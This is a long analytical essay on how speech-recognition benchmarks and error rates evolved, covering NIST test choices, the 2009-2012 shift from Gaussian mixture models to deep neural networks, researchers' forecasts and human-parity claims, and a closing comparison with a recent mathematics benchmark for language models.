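The organisers usually replaced an easy test with a harder one, which was sensible but affects how the whole chart looks. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996 the same recognition technology had an error rate below 5% on read speech and above 45% on Switchboard. Someone who looked only at the main research problem of the day would have thought that computers could hardly recognise speech. The same would be true however much recognisers improved, as long as the organisers kept choosing material that recognisers handled badly.

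An experiment by Mitch Weintraub, which Lippmann reports, shows how much the choice of material can matter. People held spontaneous telephone conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The recogniser's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings. If a benchmark switched from read to spontaneous speech in this way, its error rate would almost double, even with the same speakers and words.

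Replacing tests also affects the slopes. For example, two tests might start in the same year with an error rate of 40%, with errors falling by 30% a year on one and by 8% a year on the other. If the organisers drop a test when its error rate goes below 10%, the faster test ends after four years, at 9.6%. The slower one is at 28.7% by then and at 17.4% after ten years. The chart would show a short, steep line on the left and a long, shallow one running to the right-hand edge, so progress would appear to slow after the fourth year even though neither rate changed.

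NIST's chart has roughly this shape. Error rates fell quickly on flight queries and newspaper text in the early 1990s, and slowly on meetings after 2004. Ending the easy tests early would produce this pattern even if progress on each kind of speech had been steady. That can't be the whole explanation, because the telephone and meeting tests ended while recognisers still made many errors, and progress on telephone speech was itself slow for a period.

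Keeping a few old tests in use would have shown how much of the slowdown was real. If NIST had continued the newspaper test alongside the telephone one after 1995, the chart would show whether errors on read speech kept falling at 25% a year. The recordings and scoring software already existed, so this would have been inexpensive, but laboratories had little reason to spend time on a task their sponsor no longer cared about.

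## How deep neural networks cut error rates, 2009 to 2012

After NIST's English telephone tests ended, laboratories kept scoring new recognisers on the old recordings. In 2011 a Microsoft team reported that its system made about a third fewer errors on some of those calls than a conventional system trained on the same speech. The team had replaced the Gaussian mixture model (GMM) with a deep neural network (DNN), which has several layers of learned features. It kept the hidden Markov model (HMM), the pronunciation dictionary, the language model and the search.

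### How the network fits into the recogniser

In the early systems, the network received a window of eleven slices of sound, the one to be identified and five on either side. Each slice was a list of 39 numbers, so the full input was 429 numbers covering about an eighth of a second.

These numbers pass through several hidden layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every value yᵢ from the layer below by a weight wᵢ, adds the results to a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

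x = b + Σ wᵢ × yᵢ

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A unit in a low layer might respond to a burst of high-pitched noise, and a unit in a higher layer might respond to such a burst followed by a vowel. The network learns these features by adjusting its weights, without anyone designing them.

The last layer has one unit for each HMM state. It turns the totals into probabilities that add up to one:

P(state j | sound) = e^(xⱼ) / Σ e^(xₖ)

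where the sum runs over all the states. These are the same context-dependent states that GMM recognisers used. Microsoft's telephone recogniser had 9,304 of them, above seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. That makes about 45 million weights, of which 19 million lead into the output layer.

The HMM can't use these probabilities directly. It needs to know how likely the sound is given the state, and the network gives the reverse. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

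P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × P(sound) / P(state)

P(sound) is the same for every state and doesn't affect which words are chosen, so the recogniser leaves it out. P(state) is the state's share of all the slices in the training recordings. The conversion therefore only requires dividing each output by its state's share.

Suppose silence takes up 20% of the training slices and one state of "th" 0.1%. For a faint hiss, the network might give silence a probability of 50% and the "th" state 5%. Dividing each probability by the state's share of the training slices gives 2.5 for silence and 50 for "th", so the "th" state fits the sound twenty times as well. In *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012) found this step very important when the training recordings contained long silences, though it makes little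 difference on some tasks.

To train the network, researchers needed the correct state for every slice, but each minute of audio contained thousands of slices, too many to label by hand. They used an existing GMM recogniser to produce the labels by aligning each recording with its known transcript. They then trained the network by backpropagation, in which the training program compares the output with the label, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The DNN therefore still depended on the GMM method it replaced, and a more accurate GMM system produced better labels and so a better network.

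The early systems also used pretraining. Before any training on labeled data, each layer in turn learned to model the patterns in the layer below, which gave backpropagation a better starting point than random weights.

### What the networks of the 1990s lacked

Researchers had been combining neural networks with HMMs since the end of the 1980s, usually with a single hidden layer. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) write that neither the computers nor the learning methods of the time could train many layers on large amounts of speech, and that one layer didn't beat GMMs by enough to replace them.

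Dahl and colleagues add some less obvious handicaps of early networks. Most predicted the states of a sound without considering its neighbours, while GMM recognisers already had separate states for different contexts. Later networks took context into account indirectly, which brought only small gains. Laboratories could also split the training of a GMM among many computers, and could adapt a GMM to a speaker more easily than a network. Around 1999 many researchers compromised by using a network to supply extra inputs to a GMM, because this let them keep all the refinements that others had developed for HMMs.

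### Phones and voice search

The first of the new results came from TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud. Recognisers tested on it identify phones, the individual speech sounds, instead of words. The phone error rate is calculated like the WER, but with phones in place of words. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained networks on 462 speakers and tested them on 24 others. Their best network had an error rate of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method they list, a relative reduction of about 6%. Several other versions of their network scored between 23.4% and 24.0% on the same test, so the lead was modest.

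A graphics processor made the experiments practical. One pass of backpropagation over the training set took around 13 minutes, even for the largest networks. Adding a second hidden layer clearly helped, but with more than four, the test set error rate stayed between 23% and 24%.

A year later, *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues, 2010) reported 20.5%, using a more elaborate first stage to extract features from the sound. GMM systems were also improving on TIMIT. Hinton and colleagues list one at 21.7%, trained with methods from large-vocabulary recognition, compared with 22.4% for a standard DNN. The DNN's error rate fell to 20.7% when it was given a less processed description of the sound, which suits GMMs badly because its values are strongly correlated. The best networks were therefore only about one percentage point ahead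 of the best GMM system, and gains on TIMIT don't always carry over to harder tasks.

As far as Dahl and colleagues knew, their voice-search experiment was the first to apply this design to a large vocabulary, in this case 65,000 words. They submitted the paper in September 2010, four months after Fortner had declared the field's approach a dead end. The recordings were requests that people had spoken to Microsoft's mobile search service in 2008, such as "Denny's restaurant", with noise, music and other voices in the background. The training set contained 24 hours of these recordings.

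The researchers scored whole requests because the average request was only about two words long. A Gaussian mixture model system with discriminative training got 63.8% of requests right, and the deep neural network got 69.6%. The error rate fell from 36.2% to 30.4%, a relative reduction of 16%. About 6% of the requests contained a word outside the vocabulary, so neither system could have got them right.

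Most of the improvement over older networks came from changing what the network predicted. On the development recordings, a good GMM system got 65.5% right. A network with one hidden layer, the kind researchers had used in the 1990s, got 59.3% when it predicted plain phone states and 68.1% when it predicted 761 context-dependent states. Going from one hidden layer to five added only another 2.2 points.

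The results were also a first sign that neural networks needed less training data. An earlier GMM system for the same service got 62.9% right after training on 130 hours of transcribed requests and about 2,000 hours whose transcripts users had confirmed by clicking on a result. The DNN did better with 24 hours, although the two systems may have differed in other ways.

### Switchboard

Microsoft's and Google's voice-search recordings were private, so other laboratories couldn't check results on them, but the telephone collections were available to everyone. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) trained recognisers on 309 hours of Switchboard calls and tested them on the Fisher part of NIST's spring 2003 test. The WER was 27.4% with a discriminatively trained GMM and 18.5% with the DNN. Each recogniser went through the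 recording once and did not adapt to the speaker.

The reduction is about 32%, while IBM's fMPE removed about 7% of the errors left by older discriminative training. In a 2013 talk, *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide called the DNN "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in speech recognition. He is not a neutral judge, but none of the method changes measured under EARS reduced errors by nearly as much.

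Hinton and colleagues give error rates for several intermediate versions, which help show where the gain came from. The last column is for the Switchboard calls in NIST's March 2000 test.

| Acoustic model | Parameters | WER, 2003 Fisher calls | WER, 2000 Switchboard calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 29.4 million | 27.4% | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, one slice of sound | 43.6 million | 29.4% | 26.0% |
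| One hidden layer, eleven slices | 45.1 million | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers, eleven slices | 45.1 million | 19.6% | 17.1% |
| The same with improved labels | 45.1 million | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| The same with most weights set to zero | 15.2 million | 18.5% | 16.1% |

A one-layer network that saw a single slice of sound did worse than the GMM. Giving it a wider window of sound lowered its error rate on the Fisher calls by 3.7 points, and adding layers lowered it by another 6.1. The one-layer and seven-layer networks had the same number of weights, so the second gain came from depth, not size.

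Pretraining, which had revived interest in deep networks, contributed much less, lowering the WER on this task by less than one point. Looking back, Hinton and colleagues credit most of the gain to the window of neighbouring slices and the context-dependent states. But in their figures, depth accounts for more of the gain than the window does, though this may be because deep networks make better use of a wide window.

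A laboratory in the 1990s could hardly have trained such a network even if it had known the design. The 309 hours contain about 111 million slices. With 45 million weights and about six arithmetic operations per weight for each slice, one pass over the data takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A mid-1990s workstation running at a respectable 100 million operations a second would have needed more than nine years for one pass, and training takes several.

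### Same data and more data

In 2012 Hinton and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, published their shared view of the method. Their summary table compares DNN and GMM systems on five tasks, with two test sets for Switchboard. The relative reductions below are calculated from the table's error rates.

| Task | Hours of training speech | DNN | GMM, same data | Reduction | GMM, more data | Reduction |
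|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 Fisher calls | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 32% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) | 0.5% |
| Switchboard, 2000 Switchboard calls | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 32% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) | 6% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | 7% | – | – |
| Microsoft voice search, wrong requests | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | 16% | – | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3% | – | – | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) | 23% |
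| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | 9% | – | – |

In the telephone rows, the network made about a third fewer errors than a GMM system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. Its lead over a GMM system trained on 2,000 hours was one percentage point on one set of calls and a tenth of a point on the other. A tenth of a point is one word in a thousand, which makes no practical difference.

The GMM system trained on 2,000 hours had advantages besides the extra data. It adapted to each speaker, went through the recordings several times, combined the outputs of more than one recogniser and had 102 million parameters. The comparison therefore doesn't show that using a DNN is equivalent to having about six and a half times as much data.

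A similar increase in training speech had lowered IBM's WER by 14%, with about half of the reduction coming through the language model. Microsoft's language model, used with both the GMM and the DNN, already included the transcripts of the 2,000 hours of Fisher calls. As a rough estimate, more speech might therefore have lowered the GMM's WER by 7% to 14%, from 27.4% to between 23.5% and 25.5%. The rest of the drop to 18.6% must have come mainly from adaptation, repeated passes and combination.

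Google's result supports this reading. Its DNN made 23% fewer errors than a speaker-independent GMM system trained on far more speech. On YouTube videos and broadcast news, where the GMM systems adapted to each speaker, DNNs cut errors by only 9% and 7%, even with equal training data. The networks for these tasks were also smaller, so the stronger baselines may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

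In IBM's broadcast experiments, the network reduced errors less at later stages of building the system. The network supplied the input numbers for a GMM instead of replacing it, and with 50 hours of training speech, both approaches reached a final WER of 17.5%. At an early stage, the network lowered the WER from 24.8% to 20.6%, a relative reduction of 17%. After discriminative training and further adaptation, it lowered the WER from 18.8% to 17.5%, a relative reduction of 7%. With 430 hours, the relative reduction shrank from 13% at the early stage to 3% at the end.

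The network and the older refinements evidently removed many of the same errors. Hinton and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the network's lower layers learn to cancel out differences between speakers, as adaptation does. We therefore can't assume that a large gain over a plain GMM system would be as large over a highly refined one.

Even so, the DNN reduced the amount of recorded speech needed for training. The saving didn't extend to text, because the DNN's language model used the Fisher transcripts, and people had to record and transcribe those calls. More speech could also still improve the network's accuracy. In voice search, doubling the training set to 48 hours raised the share of correct requests from 69.6% to 71.7%, a relative reduction in errors of about 7%.

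### Against the best systems of 2004

The error rates that IBM's 2004 telephone system reached at each stage show how much work the older approach needed. Chen and colleagues give these figures for the whole of the spring 2003 test, after training on 2,100 hours:

| Stage | WER |
|---|---|
| First pass, no adaptation to the speaker | 28.0% |
| Second acoustic model, adapted to the speaker | 19.7% |
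| Third acoustic model, adapted again using the second's output | 17.4% |
| Larger language model and word-by-word choice | 16.1% |

IBM's first pass was about as accurate as Microsoft's GMM system, despite having nearly seven times as much training speech. It used a smaller model than the later stages, so a single pass could have done better. In one pass, the DNN cut the error rate from about this level to 18.5%, slightly better than IBM's second stage but clearly worse than IBM's finished system.

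The comparison is inexact because Microsoft's 18.5% covers only the Fisher calls, while IBM's figure covers the whole test. Microsoft's result would have been a record only if IBM's error rate was at least 15% higher on the Fisher calls than on the whole test. That is unlikely, since most of the IBM system's training speech came from the Fisher collection.

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, by Saon, Kuo and colleagues, gives Cambridge's error rate on the March 2000 Switchboard calls as 19.3% in 2000. On the same recordings, the big GMM system later reached 17.1% and the DNN 16.1%. A curve of the best results on these calls therefore shows the DNN lowering the error rate by only one percentage point, or 6% in relative terms, although replacing the GMM with a DNN in an otherwise similar recogniser had lowered it by 7.5 points.

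The network needed much less processing. IBM's finished system could take ten times as long as the recording, and the joint BBN and LIMSI system for the same evaluation took about 18 times as long. According to Hinton and colleagues, programmers cut the time a DNN recogniser needed for one second of speech from 1.6 seconds to 0.21 by storing the weights less precisely, or to 0.066 with a graphics processor. Some of the difference between the earlier systems and the DNN recogniser comes from seven years of faster hardware.

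### A break, a return or a saving

Results after some date show a break in trend only if they are better than the earlier trend predicts, on the same recordings and with the same limits on processing. The earlier telephone results offer two trends to project. Progress was fast under EARS. IBM gained 21% in a year, and *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports a gain of 22.8% over the team's own system of the year before. Between 2000 and 2002, the lowest official rate had fallen by only about 3% a year, on changing recordings.

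Starting from IBM's 16.1% in 2004, the fast trend gives an error rate of 3.1% by 2011, and the slow trend gives about 13%. Even very careful transcribers disagree at a rate higher than 3.1%, so nobody could reasonably have expected the fast pace to last. The DNN's 18.5% is worse than either projection, so it is not evidence of a break from the trend in the best results.

This comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, because Microsoft had not given it the adaptation, the extra speech or the repeated passes of the 2004 systems. If a DNN had removed 32% of the errors of IBM's finished system, the WER would have been 10.9%. If the gain had shrunk to 7%, as it did on broadcast news, the WER would have been 15.0%. Only the first figure would have beaten the slow trend. Over the seven years from 2004, the two figures amount to reductions of 5.4% and 1.0% a year, both far below the pace of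 EARS or of the broadcast tests in the 1990s.

On the evidence to 2012, the advance from deep neural networks is best described as a saving in recorded speech, processing and engineering work. A deep network trained on 309 hours of speech matched, in a single pass, what had previously taken 2,000 hours and several adapted recognisers. The error curve for simple, speaker-independent recognisers did show a clear break, and that curve was probably the more important one for a company running a telephone service. Whether progress had returned to its earlier trend depends on later results. IBM's 2015 error rate of 8.0% on the March 2000 Switchboard calls, half the deep network's 2011 rate, makes such a return more plausible.

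NIST's chart can't settle the matter because it ends in 2009, before any DNN result on telephone speech, and its telephone curves stop in 2004. Adding the missing points by hand can give conflicting impressions, depending on which results are compared. Plotting the DNN's 16.1% error rate after Cambridge's official 25.4% from March 2000 suggests that errors fell by 37%, but the official rate included the harder CallHome calls. On the Switchboard calls alone, the fall was 17%. Plotting the DNN's 18.5% after IBM's 15.2% from October 2004 makes the DNN seem to have made recognition worse.

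The chart also doesn't show what GMM systems could have achieved by 2011. After EARS, laboratories had no official English telephone test to prepare for, so the best published GMM result may understate what a determined effort would have produced. A fair comparison would have required running IBM's unchanged 2004 system and a DNN recogniser with all the usual refinements on new calls.

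## Comparing forecasts with what happened

In a mid-1990s survey of language technology, Zue and colleagues wrote that word error rates "continue to drop by a factor of 2 every two years", or about 29% a year. They gave no source for the figure and didn't say which tests it covered, although they warned in the same chapter that comments on the state of the art should be made in the context of a specific application.

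The claim that errors halved every two years was reasonable for the tests of the time. The halving time was 1.3 years for flight queries and 2.4 years for newspaper text. Telephone conversations are a harder check, with two possible starting points. The first published error rate on Switchboard was about 78%, in around 1993. Zue and colleagues cite a 1994 source for word recognition rates of around 50%, so the word error rate, which includes insertions, was probably somewhat above 50%. The table compares the record with projections that halve each starting rate every two years.

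| Year | Projected from 78% in 1993 | Projected from 50% in 1994 | Reported WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 15.2% (IBM, that year's test calls) |
| 2012 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 16.1% (Microsoft's deep network of 2011, Switchboard calls of 2000) |

The projected error rates are almost the same from either starting point, at about a ninth of the reported rate for 2004 and about 1/150 of it for 2012. Under the projection, recognisers would have overtaken very careful human transcribers in about 2001, which is roughly when telephone results stopped improving. The reported rate actually fell from 78% to 15.2%, halving every five years or slightly less, or nearly every six years if the series starts from 50% in 1994. Both halving times are rough because the recordings changed.

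The chapter's less precise forecasts did better. It said that machines were a long way from recognising conversational speech, and that dictation with an unlimited vocabulary, for any speaker and without pauses between words, was many years off. Dragon surprised the field in April 1997 when it began selling a dictation program that needed no pauses, but dictation for any speaker with any vocabulary was a much harder goal. "Many years" is also vague enough to be hard to prove wrong. The chapter was right about the difficulty of conversation, and would have avoided its bad projection by applying its halving rate only to the kinds of speech the rate came from.

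### What speech researchers expected

Roger Moore, who in 2003 had extrapolated error rates to zero, also surveyed attendees of a leading workshop, Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU), about their forecasts in 1997 and every six years after that. Respondents read a list of statements and wrote the year in which they expected each to become true, or an X for "never" (Moore 2005, *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*). In 1997, 81 of the 180 people present filled in the form. Their answers were so negative that the workshop agreed not to publish them, in case funding agencies saw them.

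Every later survey included the twelve statements from 1997. Most concern products, but one is about accuracy: "Speech recognition accuracy equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compiles the results of all five surveys. The table gives the median dates for some of the statements, in shortened wording.

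| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median for the twelve original statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Answers of "never" to those statements | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
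| Booking flights by voice over the telephone is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Accuracy equals the average human transcriber's | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A machine can pass for human in a ten-minute phone call | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |

In 1997 the median respondent thought human accuracy was 23 years away. In 2009 the median answer was 26 years, which moved the predicted date from 2020 to 2035. By 2021 the median had fallen to nine years. Moore and Marxer (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, suggest that confidence rose after 2009 because of deep learning and the 2011 launch of Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

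The early surveys look different depending on whether the forecasts are summarized by mean or median. Moore's 2005 paper reports means. The overall mean went from 2056 in the 1997 survey to 2055 in the 2003 survey, and he concluded that researchers had become neither more optimistic nor more pessimistic. Over the same period, the median moved ten years later. Means are a poor guide here because one respondent who writes 3001 can shift them by a decade, and because they leave out anyone who answers "never", which a median can count as later than any date. For flight booking by voice, the mean date came two years closer between 1997 and 2003 even though the share answering "never" rose from 5% to 14%.

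Many respondents seem to have predicted about the same number of years ahead regardless of when they were asked. In each of the first two surveys, the most common answers were about ten years away. One person in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", and added that the answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. The 2009 survey found no correlation between respondents' optimism and their years in the field.

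Nobody has checked independently when each statement came true. The 2021 answers are a weak substitute, because only 21 people replied and they may have been unusually optimistic. For the six statements that researchers in 1997 expected to come true by 2010, the 2021 medians are 15 to 23 years later. For three statements they expected to come true in 2020, including the one about human accuracy, the medians are only five to ten years later. The forecast for a telephone call that passes for human, originally 2050, moved 20 years earlier. By 2021 the dates up to 2010 had been past for at least eleven years and the 2020 dates for only one, while 2050 was still ahead. The nearer forecasts had much more time to slip, so the comparison doesn't show that researchers were better at long-range forecasts.

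### Forecasts about products

Like the survey respondents, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expected speech products early. Schreiber (2006), in *Bill Gates’ predictions about speech recognition*, quotes him as saying in October 1997 that within ten years speech recognition would be good enough to "become a standard part of the interface". The researchers at ASRU that year were even more hopeful about PCs. Their median date for dictation on most new machines was 2000, and none answered "never".

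Whether forecasts of this kind come true depends on what people want as well as on error rates. At the 1997 workshop, many participants firmly believed that dictation would be available on most PCs, but they weren't sure how many people would use it. Flight booking by telephone is a clearer case. By 2015, 41% of respondents thought it would never be the norm, and they pointed out that booking on the web was easier, so even a perfect recogniser would not have made that forecast come true. For voice recognition in homes and cars, however, Moore and Marxer name technical obstacles, such as competing noise and people talking over each other.

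In 2003 Moore added several predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil to the survey. Kurzweil had expected most text to be created by continuous speech recognition by 2009. The median answer in 2003 was 2100, and in 2009 more than half of the respondents said "never". They were right to reject his date, but the median answer in both surveys after 2009 was 2050. The 2009 survey was the last before deep neural networks, and the researchers who answered "never" may have been judging the technology of that year.

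Many researchers also doubted that the main methods would be replaced. In 2003, 41% of them thought that most recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models, and 47% said the same of n-grams, the language models that count short word sequences. By 2021 nobody gave either answer. The early doubters were less wrong than this suggests, because the deep networks of 2011 replaced the Gaussian mixtures but kept the hidden Markov models, and the record-setting telephone systems of 2016 and 2017 still used both hidden Markov models and n-grams alongside neural networks.

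### Predictions of a ceiling

Grace's 2013 report on progress in algorithms includes some of the most pessimistic readings of the period. One came from Moore, who claimed in 2012 that progress in transcription was slowing and that error rates for conversational speech seemed to be approaching a floor of 20% to 50%.

Error rates for telephone speech had already fallen below that range. IBM's 15.2% was eight years old by then, and Microsoft's deep network had reached 16.1% and 18.5% on two sets of calls. The range fits meetings recorded with distant microphones much better, since the lowest error rate on those was 40.6% in 2007. Grace doesn't say which tests Moore had in mind. If he was combining several kinds of conversation, a range that wide mostly reflects how much harder some are than others, and is little help in predicting where any one curve will end.

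Moore soon changed his assessment. In *Beyond Siri*, a lecture given in January 2015, he called automatic speech recognition "effectively a solved problem" and said the open challenge was to work out why someone said what they said. He probably exaggerated to make that point. Only ten months earlier, according to the timeline in his *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Google's Larry Page had admitted that speech recognition was "not very good". The median respondent at ASRU in 2015 still thought human accuracy was 15 years away.

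The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued more broadly in *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that software was far below human level at basic abilities such as vision and language understanding. Grace quotes his view that the best software for most such tasks tends to level off well short of human performance and then improve extremely slowly. In an email reproduced in her report, he says that typically an almost trivial method gives a fairly good baseline, moderate work adds a notable improvement, and a very large effort with masses of data adds somewhat more. After that, researchers can only push harder on the same methods, for steadily smaller gains.

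One of Davis's examples is information extraction, in which a program picks out facts from news stories. A graduate student's 1979 program got about 40% of the facts right, and Davis thought that systems some 35 years later scored in the mid-60s. He admits that the two figures aren't comparable, and that his impressions came mainly from work on language that he didn't follow in technical detail.

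Telephone recognition fitted Davis's description well between 1998 and 2002. After that plateau, error rates resumed falling twice, first with more data and better training under EARS and later with deep networks. Davis had allowed for important exceptions and said that startling improvements sometimes occur, so a single exception doesn't refute him. He had also limited the last stage of his pattern to "the current state of things", so his claim is about a family of methods. Using it to forecast progress on a task also requires forecasting whether the methods will change.

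Grace concluded that machine learning in many areas was making "steeply diminishing progress in terms of percentage accuracy". Percentage accuracy flattens near its limit even when errors fall steadily, and she warned that progress that slows on one measure always speeds up on another. Her evidence on transcription was also old by 2013. It consisted of Moore's claim, his data extrapolations and NIST's chart, which has no telephone results after 2004.

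Later results went against Grace's conclusion even on her own scale. On the Switchboard calls of March 2000, the published error rate fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 16.1% in 2011, a gain in accuracy of about 0.3 points a year. From 2011 to 2015 it fell to 8.0%, or about 2 points a year. Accuracy rose about seven times as fast in the later period, even though this scale tends to make progress look slower over time. Grace was describing the past and did not predict that the slowdown would last, but a reader in 2013 could easily have thought she did.

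### The claim of human parity

In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said that speech recognition would reach parity with humans within three years. His colleagues announced parity that year. On the test calls of March 2000, Xiong and colleagues report that their system had error rates of 5.8% for Switchboard and 11.0% for CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for their professional transcribers.

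The Microsoft system combined several recognisers. Some used convolutional networks, which look for the same local pattern at different places in the sound, and others used recurrent networks, which carry information from one slice of sound to the next. A first pass with an n-gram model produced up to 500 candidate transcripts for each stretch of speech. Neural language models then rescored the candidates, some predicting each word from the words before it and others from the words after it. Finally, the system merged the results.

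The paper also gives error rates for single networks on the Switchboard calls, which show how much each part contributed. A plain deep network, similar to that of 2011, scored 13.4%. Giving it a summary of each speaker's voice lowered this to 11.5%, and a newer form of discriminative training then lowered it to 10.2%. With the same two additions, the best of the newer networks reached 8.5%. The remaining improvement to 5.8% presumably came mainly from the neural language models and from combining systems.

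Most of the training speech was transcribed quickly, and on a comparable set of calls such transcripts differed on 9.6% of the words. Despite this noise, the recogniser's error rate ended up well below 9.6%. Transcribers' random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of hours of speech.

The recogniser's lead was tiny. The Switchboard part of the test has about 21,400 words, so the difference between 5.8% and 5.9% is about 21 words. On CallHome, the difference is about 65 words. "Parity" is a fair word for scores this close, but such small differences don't show that the recogniser was better.

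IBM's researchers disputed the human error rates used in the comparison. In 2017 Saon and colleagues reported a recogniser with error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome. Both were lower than Microsoft's, but the researchers said they had not reached human performance, because their best transcriber had scored 5.1% and 6.8%. The recogniser made about 8% more errors than the transcriber on Switchboard and about 50% more on CallHome. The researchers thought parity was attainable on this set of Switchboard calls but called it "a distant dream" for CallHome.

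The training data help explain the difference. IBM trained its acoustic models on 1,975 hours of speech, of which only 15 hours, less than 1%, came from CallHome. Nearly all the rest was conversation between strangers on set topics.

IBM's results on other official tests are a stronger reason for doubt. A single IBM acoustic model with an n-gram language model had an error rate of 7.2% on the Switchboard calls, but 10.7%, 10.2% and 10.1% on the telephone tests of 2002, 2003 and 2004. It made at least 40% more errors on conversations that laboratories had not spent years tuning their systems on. Some of those calls were probably harder, since the 2002 test included mobile phones, but a claim about "conversational speech" should hold for all of them.

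The older tests also make progress since 2004 look slower. If the finished IBM system improved on its single model by the same proportion on every test, its error rate on the October 2004 calls would have been about 7.7%, roughly half the 15.2% that IBM scored on them in 2004. Even with deep learning included, the error rate would have halved only once in more than twelve years, much slower than halving every two years.

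The lowest error rate on the Switchboard calls of 2000 had fallen to 4.6% by the time Faria and colleagues rescored the test in 2022.

Whether the ASRU forecasts of human accuracy came true depends on what counts as matching a human transcriber. If Microsoft's 2016 claim counts, the 1997 median of 2020 was four years too late, and the 2009 median of 2035 was 19 years too late. But respondents in 2021 still gave 2030, so they evidently didn't accept one set of telephone calls as proof that recognisers matched the average transcriber. Both readings are defensible because the survey statement doesn't specify the kind of speech, the test or how carefully the human transcribes. A forecast worded this way can be useful for tracking opinion, but people will never agree on how accurate it was.

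### Which forecasts came closest

Huang made the most accurate forecast of human-level performance, but it covered a short period, and he knew what his laboratory was working on. His employer also chose the test, hired the transcribers and announced the result, so the forecast was hardly tested independently.

Numerical forecasts varied widely depending on the period and the kind of speech the trend was based on. Suppose someone in 2011 had wanted to predict the best error rate in 2017 on the Switchboard calls of 2000, starting from the deep network's 16.1%. The table shows three trends they could have used.

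| Trend | Yearly reduction | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Same calls, 2000 to 2011 | 1.6% | 14.6% |
| All Switchboard results, from 78% in 1993 | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| The halving claim of the mid-1990s | 29% | 2.0% |

IBM's 2017 result was an error rate of 5.5%. The forecast from the flat stretch was almost three times that, and the one based on easier tasks was just over a third of it. The forecast from the longest record of the same kind of speech came closest, though it was still more than 70% too high. That record averaged over slow and fast years, which is sensible when nobody knows which kind will come next. Its closer forecast may still be partly luck, because the 78% came from a recogniser with very little training data and makes the long-run rate of progress look faster than it was.

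The four forecasts of a ceiling did badly, but they are closer to one failed forecast than to four. Fortner, Moore, Davis and Grace all wrote between 2010 and 2013 and relied on much the same record, and the spread of deep networks undermined all their interpretations at once. If deep networks had arrived ten years later, the same forecasts would have looked perceptive for a decade.

The collection is also a biased sample. People remember forecasts that were strikingly wrong or strikingly right, and Moore says his timeline includes "infamous quotations". His surveys avoid this problem because he fixed the statements in advance and kept every answer. Even without this bias, a handful of cases could not show that one kind of forecaster is better than another. Someone tossing a coin has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five yes-or-no forecasts right.

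## Reading the curves of other machine-learning benchmarks

Most current benchmarks for artificial intelligence (AI) work much like NIST's speech tests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces them back to shared tests that began in the 1980s in response to Pierce's criticism. These benchmarks now mostly test large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and operate other software. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, so the error rate is 100% minus the score.

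### A benchmark that lasted fourteen months

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. It began with 50 problems, 48 of them private. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives the best score in July 2025 as 6.3%, or three problems. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

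The error rate therefore fell from 93.7% to 2.4% in fourteen months, halving about every 2.7 months. Among the speech tests, the error rate fell fastest on flight queries, where it took 1.3 years to halve. But the 2.7-month figure depends on very few problems. One more mistake by Astra would have lengthened it to 3.3 months, and a perfect score would have made the halving time impossible to calculate, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

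The speech tests also stayed in use longer, from nearly three years for flight queries to nine for broadcast news, but those lifespans mostly reflect funding decisions. The Switchboard calls of March 2000 are a better comparison because they took about sixteen years to saturate, if Microsoft's 2016 claim of human parity marks saturation.

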